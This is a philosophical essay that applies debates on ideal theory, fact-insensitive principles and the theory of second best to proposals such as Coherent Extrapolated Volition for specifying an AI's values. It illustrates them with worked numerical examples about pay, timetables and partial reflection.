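O'Neill (1989), in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, uses the distinction to answer feminists who think liberal theories of justice are too abstract. She points out that all language is abstract to some degree, and that nobody objects to abstraction in mathematics or accountancy. She thinks the critics are usually objecting to hidden false assumptions. Theories of rational choice, for example, assume that people have information, consistency and powers of calculation that no human being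 has.

The "enhanced" people in such theories tend to have exaggerated versions of traits that only some real people have. A theory about independent individuals roughly fits a man with a salary and a wife at home, but not a poor woman who relies on others for money while her children rely on her. If theorists present independence as normal, the theory misdescribes her and makes her seem defective.

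O'Neill finds an example in Rawls. The ignorance he imposes in the original position is still abstraction, because it only keeps class and talent out of the reasoning. But Rawls also needs the people in that position to care about later generations, so he suggests thinking of them as heads of families. This requires him to assume that one member of a family can justly speak for the others. If a wife's interests conflict with her husband's, the theory cannot be used to judge whether their arrangement is fair, because it already assumes that some such arrangement is.

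O'Neill wants abstract principles that do not assume enhanced people, and then separate judgements about how to apply those principles to particular lives. She does not recommend starting from people's actual traditions, since most of these give women a lower place and a theory built on them would too. In a later version with the same title, O'Neill (1993) argues that theorists cannot avoid abstraction but can avoid fictitious premises.

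### Mills's charge and the defence of models

Mills (2005), in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology*, says O'Neill best developed the strategy he uses. He objects to "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Ideal theorists typically describe society as a collection of equal individuals with unrealistic abilities, and say little about past oppression or its effects. Mills explains that they might not notice the problem because people whose lives are closest to the ideal see the least difference between the theory and the world, and such people are overrepresented among philosophers.

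Mills distinguishes a model of how something works from a model of how it ought to work. An engineer's model of a city's actual water supply includes the leaks. It would be absurd to decide where to send repair crews using a model of a perfect supply, which has no leaks. Mills thinks philosophers do something similar when they treat a society built partly on slavery as a cooperative scheme for everyone's benefit.

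Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, makes the same charge against research on AI. Scholars from different fields can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and work together on a model of it, but find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires in actual cases. Estrada thinks this helps explain why the field has produced so many models of fairness and had so little influence on the industry. The paper offers no measurements, so it does not establish that idealization is the cause. But something similar may explain the appeal of CEV's clauses, since hardly anyone would object to being more the person they wished they were.

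Defenders of ideal theory reply that all models simplify. Zofia Stemplowska argues that false assumptions can help a theorist study one value at a time, even if the resulting principles do not guide action now. Valentini objects to idealizations mainly when they misdescribe the circumstances in which people are supposed to apply the theory. Barrett sorts assumptions by the theorist's reasons for making them, and accepts one made for convenience as long as the conclusions remain about as reliable as they would be without it.

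In physics, for example, if we assume there is no air resistance, we calculate that anything dropped from two metres lands after about 0.64 seconds. The same false assumption gives an accurate time for a steel ball but a much too short one for a feather.

Mills could accept nearly all of this and still complain that ideal theorists rarely check whether their simplifications are harmless, as ignoring air resistance is for a falling ball but not for a feather. He accepts abstraction that reflects how society actually works, such as the concept of patriarchy. Kong (2017), in *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology*, doubts that even this kind is safe, because someone has to judge whose experiences matter enough to include, and power influences that judgement. Serene Khader worries that a description can give too much weight to the interests and perspectives of dominant groups without stating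 anything false. So designers of computed reflection should be suspicious of what they leave out as well as of what they assume.

### What the clauses leave out and assume

Computing CEV involves asking what Fred would want if he knew more. This question doesn't assume that he does know more, so it is not itself an idealization. Designers introduce false assumptions when they take something for granted about the imagined process, such as that it has only one possible outcome. The table applies O'Neill's distinction to four of Yudkowsky's clauses and to Christiano's definition, in which a simulated person with unlimited computing power writes down a goal for the AI.

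| Specification | What it leaves out | What it may falsely assume | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | How people come to learn things, and what they would rather not know | A person can absorb any amount of information and remain the same judge | The AI follows the tastes of an enlarged mind that the actual person would not recognize |
| "Thought faster" | Tiredness, deadlines and the cost of thinking | More thinking removes mistakes and adds none | An early mistake shapes centuries of careful reasoning |
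| "More the people we wished we were" | Traits that people would like to lose | Each person has one settled wish about their character, and nobody has pressed it on them | The AI completes a bad upbringing |
| "Grown up farther together" | Distance, language barriers and lack of time to meet | People influence each other on fair terms | The AI mistakes submission for agreement |
| Christiano's isolated person | Other people, and the pressures of ordinary life | One person can stay sane and fair-minded through unlimited time in a strange world | One person's quirks determine everyone's future |

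These assumptions are harmless when the result does not depend on them. For example, Fred needs to learn only one fact to ask for the box with the diamond, so it does not matter whether he could survive learning a trillion facts.

The clause about the people we wished we were is riskier. Suppose a woman has grown up among people who think ambition is unbecoming in women, and she sincerely wishes she had less of it. An AI that extrapolates her without her ambition removes the trait that might have led her to question her upbringing. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve but would be horrified by that wish if he hated Steve less. This example makes the clause look safer than it is, because most of us already agree that Fred would be better without his hatred. In both cases, the AI gives a person's wish about their character priority over another part of that character.

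Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" leaves designers to decide which social forces the calculation should include. He wants to include those that make people nicer, and he suggests that it could leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Suppose an AI models a landlord and his tenant talking for a hundred years. If he can still evict her, she may adopt his view of rents out of fear. If the AI removes his power, it assumes something false about them and works out what they would think in a different society. Removing the power would usually be better, because the designers then have to say what they changed and other people can dispute it. If they leave it in, the tenant's fear affects the result without anyone having decided that it should.

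Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, claimed only that his goal was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The simulated person starts out isolated and can use the computer to model other people, but nothing forces that person to listen to them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a post on a personal blog, raises the smaller issue that people differ in the physical surroundings that help them think, so the builders have to decide whether the virtual world includes touch and movement. According to the post, every such decision is also a decision about what matters to ethical reasoning, and could strongly affect conclusions reached after hundreds of simulated years. Nobody has run the simulation, so the post is right that the builders have to choose before they can know whether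 touch would matter.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want with full information. This definition has a problem even when no AI is involved. To compare two lives properly, an adviser seems to need to know what each is like from the inside, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one may be able to know this about every life a person could lead.

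Sobel considered an adviser who experiences the lives one after another. What she learned from each would depend on the earlier ones. After a life as a surgeon in a large city, she could not find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious village and never hear of any alternative. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then she would remember having been completely devout and completely sceptical, and she could not tell from those memories which outlook to use in comparing the lives. Sobel also worried that an adviser so superior to us might regard an ordinary life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and wish for that life to end.

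Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. How people respond to a fact depends on their character, so an impatient man may need more patience before he can appreciate a life of quiet prayer. If we give him every trait he needs to appreciate every possible life, we have replaced him with somebody else, and it is no longer clear why he should take that person's advice. Full information is then an idealization in O'Neill's sense, because the theory relies on an enhanced person whom nobody resembles.

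Defenders can reply that perhaps advisers need only the relevant information. Lonnie's adviser needed to know about dehydration but did not need to have lived as a monk. This reply works well when the question is whether Lonnie should drink a glass of milk. When the question is whether people should live for five hundred years, people disagree about both the answer and which information is relevant. Sobel's and Rosati's objections therefore become more serious as an extrapolation gets longer, which gives CEV's designers another reason to be wary of extrapolating far.

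### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies idealizing, a question that would remain even if full information were possible. To find out the time, we ask someone with a working watch in good light because that person is likely to be right, though the time does not depend on what anyone thinks it is. We might similarly trust calm, well-informed people about what is valuable because they are better at detecting it.

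But many philosophers hold that people's attitudes *make* things valuable, so there is no independent value to detect. Enoch asks why these philosophers then appeal to the attitudes people would have under better conditions instead of their actual attitudes. They could answer that idealized attitudes give more plausible results, but this looks like an ad hoc way to save the theory from counterexamples.

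Sobel defended idealization against Enoch, despite his own doubts about full information. He argued that a desire is for something as it really is, and that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they desire. In an example from Carlsmith, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but does not know that it is an unconscious robot. If he learned this, he would no longer care about its happiness in the same way, and we do not need an independent fact about value to see why his informed attitude should count for more. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

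Other philosophers compare value to colour. Even if a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, we judge its colour in daylight rather than under a green lamp. So an idealization can be legitimate even if there is no independent truth for it to track. However, people already agree to judge colour in daylight, and not much depends on that choice, but they would not agree on whether a believer's real values are those she has before or after a year of reading sceptics.

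Sobel's reply justifies "knew more" better than it justifies the other clauses. Alfred was wrong about a fact, but a woman who enjoys her colleague's failures and wishes she didn't may not be wrong about any fact, so an AI will not learn which attitude to follow from more accurate information. Someone who believes that value is independent of attitudes does not face Enoch's question, but has to show that people who satisfy the clauses would be good at detecting value.

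### Too many ideal selves

Carlsmith had more or less accepted that he should value whatever an idealized version of himself would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he tries to imagine that version in detail. "Galaxy Joe" has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, and his ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them. He can explain this to the actual Joe only as "kind of like happiness". Galaxy Joe thinks it would be a ridiculous mistake for Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith cannot tell whether Galaxy Joe has understood something precious or gone wrong, and he doubts that any fact settles the matter.

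He also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has heard about the novel may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had given him an insight. What he ends up valuing may depend on whether his idealization includes the novel and on the order in which he reads it and other books. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that Fred's different possible future selves would probably design different AIs.

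It is hard to choose between idealizations. We cannot determine from facts alone whether to prefer the reactions of an empathetic person or a detached one. Designers could ask each person which process they endorse, but people are often undecided about this, and deferring to them would make their opinions about idealization the only ones that could never be mistaken. Asking the idealized person is circular, since someone whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks does not help for long, because even if ten copies of Joe have thought for a thousand years, he can still ask why there were not a hundred copies.

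One response is to rely on what many idealizations agree on. Carlsmith thinks none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want him to spend his resources eating bricks or torturing cats. Similarly, people who cannot agree on a voting rule may all reject one under which everybody loses. Such partial agreement resembles Sen's partial orderings and is enough to rule out some terrible goals. But Carlsmith uses his present values to decide which selves are plausible. Agreement among those selves is weaker evidence if he excluded others who would have disagreed.

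In the comments on *On the limits of idealized values*, a reader suggests taking small steps, with people at each step approving the next. People might first remove the risk of extinction and some destructive conflicts, and then decide how to continue from there. Carlsmith agrees that deferring to such a process is reasonable. The reader admits that even the early steps depend on values, because those steps can change the balance of power between groups, or between one person's conflicting desires.

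Carlsmith responds by no longer looking for a self with final authority. He treats idealized selves as possible advisers and decides how far to trust each. He tends to trust an imaginary "ghost" of himself that can go anywhere and watch anything but is not much cleverer than he is. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that he could simply reject that self. He says he has not worked all this out, and it is unclear how such a choice could avoid being either arbitrary or an attempt to meet some further standard.

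This view is attractive for one person planning a life. It is less helpful to the builders of a powerful AI, because if they choose the advisers, everyone else has to live with their choice. The builders could avoid this by having the AI only report what several idealizations recommend, as the mayor could do with his forecast, but then the AI would not act on its own answer.

### Checking an idealization

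An idealization is harmless for a given purpose if replacing it with something truer would not change any conclusion that people act on. Designers could partly check this by varying the assumptions. Suppose they must decide whether the simulated people think for a century or a millennium, read certain books early or late, and think alone or in company. Combining these choices gives eight versions. If all eight oppose letting chimpanzees die out, that result does not depend on which of these options the designers choose.

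Now suppose five of the eight versions would abolish inherited wealth, including all four with company but only one of the four without. Adding company, with everything else the same, changes the answer in three cases out of four, while changing the length of time or the order of the books changes it in only one. A designer who looked only at the majority would miss the reason for it. Designers who compared the versions would know to examine how they modelled the company, particularly who in it had power over whom.

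All eight versions may still share a false assumption, for example that everyone has left detailed records of what they think. People who don't fit the usual assumptions, including the poor women O'Neill discusses, should therefore help choose which assumptions to vary. If the designers choose alone, they may never test the assumptions that suit people like themselves.

Some assumptions have no realistic replacement. Nobody can compare an actual person with one who has unlimited time, but designers could compare simulated people's answers after ten, a hundred and a thousand years. If the answers stop changing, this is some evidence that the exact length does not matter. If they keep changing, the designers' choice of when to stop determines the answer.

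## Which facts idealized reflection may rely on

Designers also have to decide which facts about people an AI may use when it computes their idealized reflection. Many people work harder for higher pay, and some are prejudiced against their neighbours. An AI that treats both facts as fixed may recommend arrangements that suit greedy and prejudiced people, but if it ignores them, it may recommend arrangements that would fail. G. A. Cohen's claim that the most basic principles of justice do not depend on facts raises a similar problem for political philosophers.

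### Cohen's chain of reasons

The people in Rawls's original position know general facts about psychology and society. Rawls thought that without this knowledge they could not tell what any principle would lead to, and so could not choose. Cohen (2003) argues in *Facts and principles* that principles chosen this way cannot be basic.

By a principle, Cohen means a general directive about what people ought to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the argument in three premises:

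1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which people could go on holding even if they stopped believing the fact.
3. This series of explanations comes to an end. Few people think there are infinitely many principles, and someone who had to go on explaining forever would not know why she held the principles she did.

Cohen concludes that every principle that depends on a fact also depends on a *fact-insensitive* principle, whose truth does not depend on any fact.

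In one of Cohen's examples, a woman believes that people should keep their promises because, if they don't, others can't safely pursue their projects. Asked why that matters, she says that we should help people to pursue their projects. She would still believe this if she learned that broken promises don't harm anyone's projects, though she might then stop caring about promises. Her belief about projects may depend on another fact, that people are happy only if they can pursue their projects. This fact matters to her because she thinks we should promote happiness. If no further fact supports that principle, her chain of reasons ends there.

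Cohen claims that anyone who reasons from facts to principles must hold some principle of this kind, not that this last principle is true. His argument also leaves open how people discover basic principles. In a comment on Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka points out that gravity explains why a ball falls, although we learn about gravity by watching balls fall. Similarly, people might discover a fact-insensitive principle by thinking about ordinary, fact-filled cases. Mandle doubts that explaining why a principle is true can be separated from giving reasons to believe it. He adds that our most secure moral judgements are about beings like us. Cohen himself finds it bewildering to say which principles would apply to adults who lived for only 24 hours.

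According to Cohen, Rawls confused basic principles with *rules of regulation*, which people adopt for their effects. A speed limit outside a school, for example, depends on how fast drivers can brake and is not a basic truth about justice.

### Replies to Cohen

A common reply is that Cohen's argument may be correct but makes little difference. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes principles that mention a fact from principles that apply only if a fact holds. "If a being can feel pain, do not cause it pain" mentions a fact, but someone could accept it in a world where nothing felt pain. If Cohen allows basic principles like this one, a follower of Rawls can rewrite any principle as "In a society where these facts hold, do this" and call the result fact-insensitive. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that this conditional does not explain why the facts matter,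 which is what Cohen wanted a basic principle to do.

In *Political philosophy for Earthlings*, David Miller (2013) thinks Cohen relies on too narrow a view of explanation. In Cohen's examples, a fact supports a principle only by combining with another principle to entail it. But a fact can support a claim without entailing it. For example, a small bird with an orange breast in an English garden is probably a chaffinch, though it might not be. A fact can also be a precondition for a principle. Miller thinks liberty is valuable for humans because they can make self-conscious choices about how to live. A cow cannot imagine being in a different field, so she loses nothing comparable if the farmer chooses her field for her. If people were like cows in this respect, nobody would have a reason to propose a principle of liberty. Miller thinks we can see this directly, without deriving it from a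 more basic principle.

Cohen could ask why the capacity for choice is relevant to liberty when the capacity to sneeze is not. Any answer looks like a further principle, though Miller would say it only restates the connection. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Miller's case against Cohen fails. Other critics dispute the claim that the chain must end, and Ypi (2012) argues that Cohen's demand for explanations leads to an infinite regress. In a doctoral thesis, da Costa finds that whether Cohen's claim survives depends on what counts as an explanation. It does if explaining something means fitting it into a pattern that unifies many other things.

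The chain could also end in a principle about how to theorize. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, defend constructivists, who hold that principles are valid because a suitable procedure selects them. A constructivist can justify using such a procedure by saying that nobody has a compelling proof for or against independent moral facts, and that we should not start from assumptions beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. That last principle depends on no fact, as Cohen requires, but it does not directly tell anyone how to act. Rawls's principles could then be the most basic ones that guide action and still depend on facts. Cohen replies that Rawls's procedure already assumes that people are free and equal, which is a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that equality may only reflect the fact that nobody can prove their own view, but they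 admit that they have only sketched this derivation.

Cohen and these critics were writing about justice, but their dispute also bears on computed reflection. What people would want after ideal reflection is a fact in Cohen's sense. Suppose an AI correctly reports that humanity would want to end animal farming. To conclude from this that it should close the farms, the AI also needs the principle that an AI should do what people would want after reflection. No report about what people would want can establish that principle. Yudkowsky's CEV lets the AI ask whether people would want a different procedure, but the answer is another fact about what people would want, and the AI would need the same principle to act on it.

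Even if the designers could call this a principle of method, since it tells the AI how to choose goals, other people would still need a reason to accept it. Ronzoni and Valentini imagine a group of people with conflicting moral views, one of whom proposes to "ask Rex" what to do. The others have no reason to agree unless they think Rex knows better than they do, and the same would be true if Rex were an AI.

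### Unwilling but able

Even if basic principles do not depend on facts, they might still have to stay within what people can do, a constraint philosophers often call "ought implies can". Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts this constraint for the sake of argument but denies that selfishness makes anyone unable to act justly. On his test, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and did not give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at will fails this test, even though someone might draw it by luck. In an example from Estlund's later work, Bill can take out his garbage, though he is too selfish to bring himself to do it.

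Bill's selfishness does not excuse him, and Estlund thinks it would not excuse him even if everyone were equally selfish. He imagines other people lining up behind Bill to ask whether their selfishness excuses them. The answer to each is no, however long the line is. Some men cannot stand being at a business meeting with a woman. Even if this were part of men's nature, it would still be unjust for them to exclude women.

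Estlund holds that people may be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do. David Wiens objects in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that motivational limits restrict what justice demands of a person who has made a good-faith effort to overcome them. A man who has tried and failed for years to become less selfish seems, by Estlund's own test, unable to do so. Estlund (2015) defends his view in *Reply to Wiens*.

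But some motives that limit what people can bring themselves to do are not vices. Plato's *Republic* requires some parents to give up their infants for the community to raise. Many parents could not bring themselves to do this, and hardly anyone would blame them. Estlund agrees that only some of these limits are morally objectionable. We therefore need to know whether a motive is a fault, as well as how common it is. A theorist who treats every such motive as a fault may demand that people give up something valuable.

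Even a clear fault matters in deciding what to do next. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor owes a journal a book review, but if he accepts the assignment he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept, because he will not write it. An adviser who assumed he wouldn't procrastinate would tell him to accept, and the journal would get no review. But an adviser who treated his procrastination as a limit on his duties would have to conclude that he owes the journal nothing.

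### Sorting the facts

An AI could therefore treat the same fact differently depending on whether it is working out what people would value or advising them what to do now. The table sorts four kinds of fact this way. The sorting extends the philosophers' arguments, and the examples are invented.

| Kind of fact | Example | Working out what people would value | Advising people now |
|---|---|---|---|
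| General human psychology | Parents love their own children more than other people's | Keep it unless there is reason to think it a fault | Hold it fixed |
| Present attitudes and prejudices | Some managers avoid hiring foreigners | Ask whether the attitude would survive better information, and do not assume it is justified if it would | Expect it, and protect the applicants |
| Power and compliance | Workers keep quiet because they fear dismissal, and employers ignore safety laws | Remove the fear, and do not treat breaking the law as a reason to weaken it | Estimate who will obey and who can retaliate |
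| Technological possibility | Surgeons have too few donor hearts | Leave it open, because it may change | Use present technology and realistic forecasts |

People's present attitudes are the hardest facts to classify as permissible or not. Miller thinks political philosophers should propose only principles that citizens could come to accept through reasoned discussion. They should reject a principle if citizens would find its consequences abhorrent, as most people would find the abolition of the family. He also thinks it would be wrong to hide those consequences and wait for attitudes to change. *Facts, principles, and global justice*, a 2020 article on Miller's method, objects that the method risks bias toward the status quo. An AI that used Miller's test in a slave-owning society might have rejected the abolition of slavery. Designers could have the AI report conclusions that people would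 find abhorrent but not act on them. This would keep Miller's demand for openness without excluding conclusions because of present attitudes.

A rule's dependence on technology is easier to overlook. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that rules of justice would be pointless if everything people wanted were abundant. If laboratories could grow as many hearts as patients needed, a rule for allocating donor hearts would be pointless too, but an AI that held present technology fixed might still recommend it.

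### How much to pay the talented

Cohen's argument about pay shows how much can depend on one fact about motives. If talented people work hard only for higher pay, and their extra work helps the poor, Rawls's difference principle, which puts the worst-off first, permits the higher pay. But as a review in Mises Daily explains, the poor would gain more if the talented worked just as hard without the higher pay. Cohen concludes that talented people who believe in equality should try to do this, and that they cannot excuse their demands for more pay by calling them a psychological fact.

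Suppose an engineer and a cleaner share everything they produce. The cleaner produces 20. The engineer produces 100 with ordinary effort and 160 with hard work, but will work hard only if paid at least *s* more than the cleaner. An AI looks for the arrangement that gives the cleaner the most. If the engineer makes an ordinary effort, they share 120 and get 60 each.

| How the AI treats the engineer's demand | Recommendation | Engineer gets | Cleaner gets |
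|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it fixed at 40 | Hard work for unequal pay | 110 | 70 |
| Changes it to 0 | Hard work for equal pay | 90 | 90 |
| Leaves it as a variable, *s* | If *s* is below 60, hard work for unequal pay | 90 + *s*/2 | 90 − *s*/2 |
| | If *s* is above 60, ordinary effort for equal pay | 60 | 60 |

Cohen would accept 110 and 70 as a possible rule of regulation but not as a description of justice. According to a review of his 2008 book *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, Cohen reads Rawls as first arguing for equality, because every cause of inequality is morally arbitrary, and then allowing inequalities that benefit everyone. Cohen thinks the second step relies on a consideration unrelated to justice. Johannsen points out that this undermines Cohen's earlier criticism of Rawls, because if the difference principle is only a rule of regulation, Rawls can consistently decline to apply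 it to people's personal choices.

If a government introduced equal pay because the AI had assumed a generous engineer, the actual engineer would go back to ordinary effort, and the cleaner would get 60 instead of 70. Estlund agrees that institutional proposals are worthless if they ignore how people will behave. But an AI that treats the engineer's demand for extra pay as fixed can be exploited. If the engineer learns that the AI takes his word for it, he can claim to need 59 more than the cleaner. The AI will agree, because the cleaner still gets 60.5, slightly more than the 60 under equal pay.

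Setting the demand to zero may also be unfair to the engineer. Perhaps 15 of the 40 makes up for nights away from his children, and only the other 25 is greed. The AI should then use 15, which gives the engineer 97.5 and the cleaner 82.5. To find this figure, it has to judge which motives are faults. CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would remove the engineer's greed if he wishes he were less greedy. But if he is happy to be greedy, the clause leaves his greed in place, and the cleaner's share depends on how the engineer feels about his own character. Estlund would not let those feelings determine what justice requires.

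### Answers that depend on facts

The AI could report the last two rows of the table and leave people to find out how much the engineer really needs and decide whether to pay it or try to change it. For example, they could train more engineers, or persuade this one that his demand is unfair. If the AI gave a single verdict of 110 and 70, it would hide these choices by presenting his demand as fixed.

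Kofman's complaint about conditionals also applies here. Suppose the AI gives only the rule "If the engineer insists on 40 more, pay it." The reason might be that paying helps the cleaner, or that the engineer has a right to set his own terms. If he later insists on 80, the cleaner would get only 50. Concern for the cleaner would then favor refusing, but the engineer's right would favor paying. People can't apply the rule to the new case unless the AI also reports the principle behind it.

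A full list of conditional answers would soon become too long to read, since 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations. The AI would have to choose which answers to show, and its choice could steer people's decisions as much as a verdict would. It would help if people could ask which single change in the facts would reverse the AI's advice, and also test changes of their own.

Conditional answers still depend on a basic principle, which in every row of the table is that the cleaner's income matters most. Someone who cared only about total production would meet any demand the engineer made, because his hard work raises the total from 120 to 180. The AI could calculate the results for both principles, but people could not determine which one to use from a description of the engineer and the cleaner.

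## Whether coming closer to the ideal makes things better

Even if designers chose the right facts and the right basic principle, no computer could work through an ideal reflection in full. An AI might give people's simulated selves most of the relevant facts, some extra patience and a few years of discussion. This might not be better than nothing, and bringing it closer to the ideal might not improve it. In the 1950s, two economists showed that bringing a market closer to the ideal can fail to improve it.

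### The theorem of second best

Under demanding conditions, perfectly competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. No actual economy meets these conditions, and in 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that governments can then lower welfare by bringing as many markets as possible close to perfect competition. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates their mathematics from the economics, which makes it easier to see how far the result extends.

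To illustrate the theorem, suppose a school has 12 hours a week for maths, reading and sport, and that a timetable's value is the three numbers of hours multiplied together. The best timetable gives each subject 4 hours and is worth 64. Then the government orders the school to teach twice as much maths as sport. If the school still gives reading and sport equal time, as in the ideal timetable, it teaches 6 hours of maths, 3 of reading and 3 of sport, which is worth 54. But 5⅓ hours of maths, 4 of reading and 2⅔ of sport would be worth about 57. Although the order concerns only maths and sport, it is no longer best to give reading and sport equal time.

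The general proof has the same structure. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of *n* things, F the value of any combination, and G = 0 the limit on what is possible, such as the 12 hours. Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change as xᵢ increases.

1. To maximize F within the limit, we set the rates of change of F − λG to zero, where λ is a number to be found. This gives Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every *i*.
2. Dividing each equation by the last one removes λ and leaves Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ. These are the ideal conditions. In the school, they require equal hours.
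3. Now suppose that something prevents the first condition from holding, so that F₁/Fₙ = kG₁/Gₙ, where *k* is not 1. The government's order does this with *k* = ½.
4. To find the best option that remains, we set the rates of change of F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − kG₁/Gₙ) to zero. If Hᵢ is the rate of change of the part in brackets, then Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ.
5. Dividing by the last equation again gives Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ).

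The result matches the old condition only if μ = 0 or Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hₙ/Gₙ. But μ cannot be 0, because then all the old conditions would hold, including the one we have just ruled out, and the second equation need not hold. Lipsey and Lancaster conclude that the remaining conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

"In general" allows for exceptions. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra (2024) point out that the proof requires smooth functions, and say that the theorem does not apply when F and G are separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms with one variable apiece. This exception is narrow, because separability preserves only the balance between things that the obstacle does not involve. The school's problem is separable, since maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of its factors' logarithms, yet the right balance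 between reading and sport still changed. If the school had 16 hours and also taught music, it should still give reading and music 4 hours each after the order.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who do not know how the parts of a system interact should follow the ideal rules wherever they can. He assumed that a small departure from an ideal rule is as likely to help as to harm, and that welfare falls faster the further a policy is from the best one, so departing from the rule does more harm than good on average. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replies that governments rarely start from the ideal rule, so the same reasoning would favor keeping whatever policy they have. He also rejects the assumption about falling welfare, because it implies that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole community's welfare to zero. Without that assumption,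 people who do not know how the parts interact have no general reason to prefer any policy.

Lipsey considers an economy with three goods, none of which would ideally be taxed. He calculates that if one good is untaxed and another carries a fixed tax of 10%, abolishing any tax of up to 9.6% on the third good lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the third good lowers welfare.

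### From markets to justice

The political philosopher Robert Goodin uses the example of buying a car to show that the option sharing the most features with the ideal may not be the best one available. Suppose your ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce, and the dealer has none. A new silver Ford shares two of its three features, but you may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which shares none. Goodin thinks that, similarly, if we can't have liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity all at once, getting as many of them as possible may not be best. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, among others, apply the point to institutions, where the best feasible arrangement may look nothing like the ideal one.

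These are analogies, because the theorem does not cover a choice between car colours, which do not vary smoothly. Hammerton and Patra also find that philosophers often misstate the theorem. Goodin, for example, reads Lipsey and Lancaster as showing that the second-best option cannot resemble the ideal in any respect, but they showed only that it need not.

Estlund does not rely on the theorem. He considers the inference that if a set of conditions is valuable as a whole, then any part of the set becomes more valuable when we add another condition from the set. One counterexample refutes this. A doctor prescribes one pill for a heart condition and another to control the first pill's severe side effects. If the pharmacy has only one of them, taking it may be worse than taking neither. The counterexample does not show how often the inference fails, and the inference holds for many other prescriptions,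 such as eye drops and a rub for a sprained ankle.

Many philosophers thought that the theorem could affect the choice of institutions but not the principles that institutions should serve. Wiens tries to extend it to those principles. He imagines a theorist who identifies the ideal society by finding the best possible balance between freedom, equality and security. If something prevents the ideal balance between two of these values, the ideal balance between another pair may no longer be worth having. This follows from the theorem if the theorist weighs values against each other smoothly.

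However, Wiens's numerical example does not work as he intends. He multiplies freedom *f*, equality *e* and security *s* to get a society's value, and sets the limit at f + e²s² = 1. He supposes that a society cannot have the ideal balance between freedom and security but could have the ideal balance between freedom and equality. But both balances require f = 2e²s², so a society that lacks one also lacks the other. The school example does not have this problem, and the general result does not depend on his numbers.

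Wiens adds that only an obstacle to an ideal *balance* triggers the theorem. The school shows why the wording of an ideal matters. Reading keeps its ideal four hours after the government's order, so "four hours of reading" would have been good advice to write down, but "as much reading as sport" would not. In *Assessing ideal theories* (2016), Wiens concludes that second-best theory does not refute the use of ideals as targets in general. But to use them that way, ideal theorists have to study causes and compare imperfect arrangements, which they usually regard as someone else's job.

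### Knowledge without goodwill

Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve, shows how partial reflection could go wrong. Suppose an AI will act on what Fred would want if he had more knowledge, more goodwill, or both. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | No added goodwill | Added goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| **No added knowledge** | 5 | 6 |
| **Added knowledge** | 2 | 10 |

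Without knowledge or goodwill, Fred is dangerous but does not know where Steve lives. Knowledge alone makes things worse, because Fred then knows where to find Steve. Goodwill alone helps a little, since Fred means well but does not know what Steve needs. With both, Fred can make peace with Steve and help him.

If we count features, Fred with knowledge alone is closer to the ideal than Fred with neither knowledge nor goodwill, but adding the knowledge lowers the value from 5 to 2 when he still hates Steve. When he does not hate Steve, adding it raises the value by 4. This is a practical concern because designers may find it easier to give a simulated person more facts than more goodwill, since facts are available in libraries and people disagree about what goodwill is.

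Knowledge can also do harm when knowledge and goodwill come in degrees. Let *k* and *g* be the amounts of each, from 0 to 1. The formula 5 − 3k + g + 7kg gives the four values in the table and interpolates smoothly between them. The value changes with *k* at a rate of 7g − 3, so a little more knowledge helps only if Fred has more than 3/7 of full goodwill. Even if *k* and *g* rise from zero at the same rate, the value falls slightly at first and returns to 5 only when each reaches 2/7.

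### When approximation is safe

Coming closer to the ideal is safe if each improvement helps regardless of which others have been made. If knowledge alone were worth 7 instead of 2, adding knowledge or goodwill would help with or without the other, and designers could add them in any order. The two could still do more together than the sum of what each does alone, as long as adding one never makes things worse.

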